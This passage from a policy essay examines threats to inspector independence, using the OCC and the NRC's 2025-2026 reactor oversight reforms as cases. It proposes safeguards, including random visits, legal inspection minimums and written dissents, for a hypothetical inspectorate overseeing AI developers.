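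| Reports repeat the operator's explanations without evidence | The explanations are true | Ask for the record that supports each one |
| Surprise visits always come at the same time of day | Staffing limits the choice | Choose the times at random |
| A resident argues the company's case in internal meetings | The inspectorate's rule really is unreasonable | Ask inspectors at other companies |

The change from formal findings to informal advice deserves particular attention because the company may reward its managers for avoiding formal criticism. GAO notes that bankers can earn bonuses for receiving no supervisory actions from the OCC. GAO recommended that the OCC track examiners' informal recommendations, but the OCC continued to disagree, saying that its internal reviews had found no misuse and that banks don't have to follow the recommendations.

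Managers should treat these signs as reasons to look more closely, because the numbers at one site will be small. If a resident reported 12 discrepancies in the first year and 6 in the third, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The hidden tests proposed earlier would give stronger evidence if some of the records carried the name of the inspector's own site.

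Inspectors also need a way to report concerns about a colleague or a manager. OCC examiners who cannot settle a disagreement with their supervisors can take it to an ombudsman outside their chain of command. The OCC forbids retaliation, but the process is not anonymous. Anonymity would be difficult in an inspectorate of forty people, so the ombudsman should probably belong to another agency.

### Pressure from above

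An inspectorate's leaders, or the politicians above them, can weaken inspection at every site at once. Rotation does not protect against this, because the new inspector gets the same instructions as the old one.

The NRC has faced this kind of pressure since 2025. A 2024 law and a presidential order to reform the agency led its staff to review the basic inspection program, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). Staff estimated that their proposed changes would cut direct inspection hours by 38%, which the NRC called the most substantial change since the program began.

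Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that in 2025 the NRC began telling inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of the higher number it normally expected. The commission then dropped five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moved their most important parts into others, according to the same article. It also changed how inspectors decide whether a problem is more than minor. The agency expects fewer findings of very low safety significance as a result, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026).

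The NRC has reasonable arguments for these changes. The procedures it dropped had rarely found performance problems, and its staff based the changes on more than 25 years of experience, the safety importance of each area and surveys of inspectors. Every operating plant will still have at least two resident inspectors. Cutting unimportant checks could give inspectors more time for important ones, but only if the agency lets them keep the hours saved.

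The NRC now lets residents stay at one plant for up to ten years, and it is making its regional team inspections smaller and less frequent. This combination is worrying for independence because it relaxes two protections against cultural capture at about the same time. The agency also expects fewer minor findings, so if a resident starts reporting fewer findings, it will be harder to tell whether that is a warning sign.

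One of the NRC's own measures uses the diversity of resident inspectors' experience to assess their objectivity. It received the worst rating, red, for 2025. Aird attributes this to the government shutdown late that year and expects the rating to recover in 2026. The shutdown may be the cause, since several other measures also worsened, but it would not explain a rating that is still red after a year without a shutdown.

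The agency's inspector general has recognized the broader risk. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) lists reforming nuclear regulation "while Ensuring Regulatory Integrity" as the first challenge.

An AI inspectorate would probably face stronger pressure. Governments want their own developers to succeed, and a finding that a developer broke a pause could embarrass ministers who had vouched for that developer. A law could set a minimum number of inspections and visiting-team days at each site and require the inspectorate to publish how many it completed. Leaders could still reduce the program, but they would have to change the law or publicly miss the minimum. Inspectors should also have the right to attach a written dissent to any report that a manager changes, and an outside auditor should be able to read the dissent.
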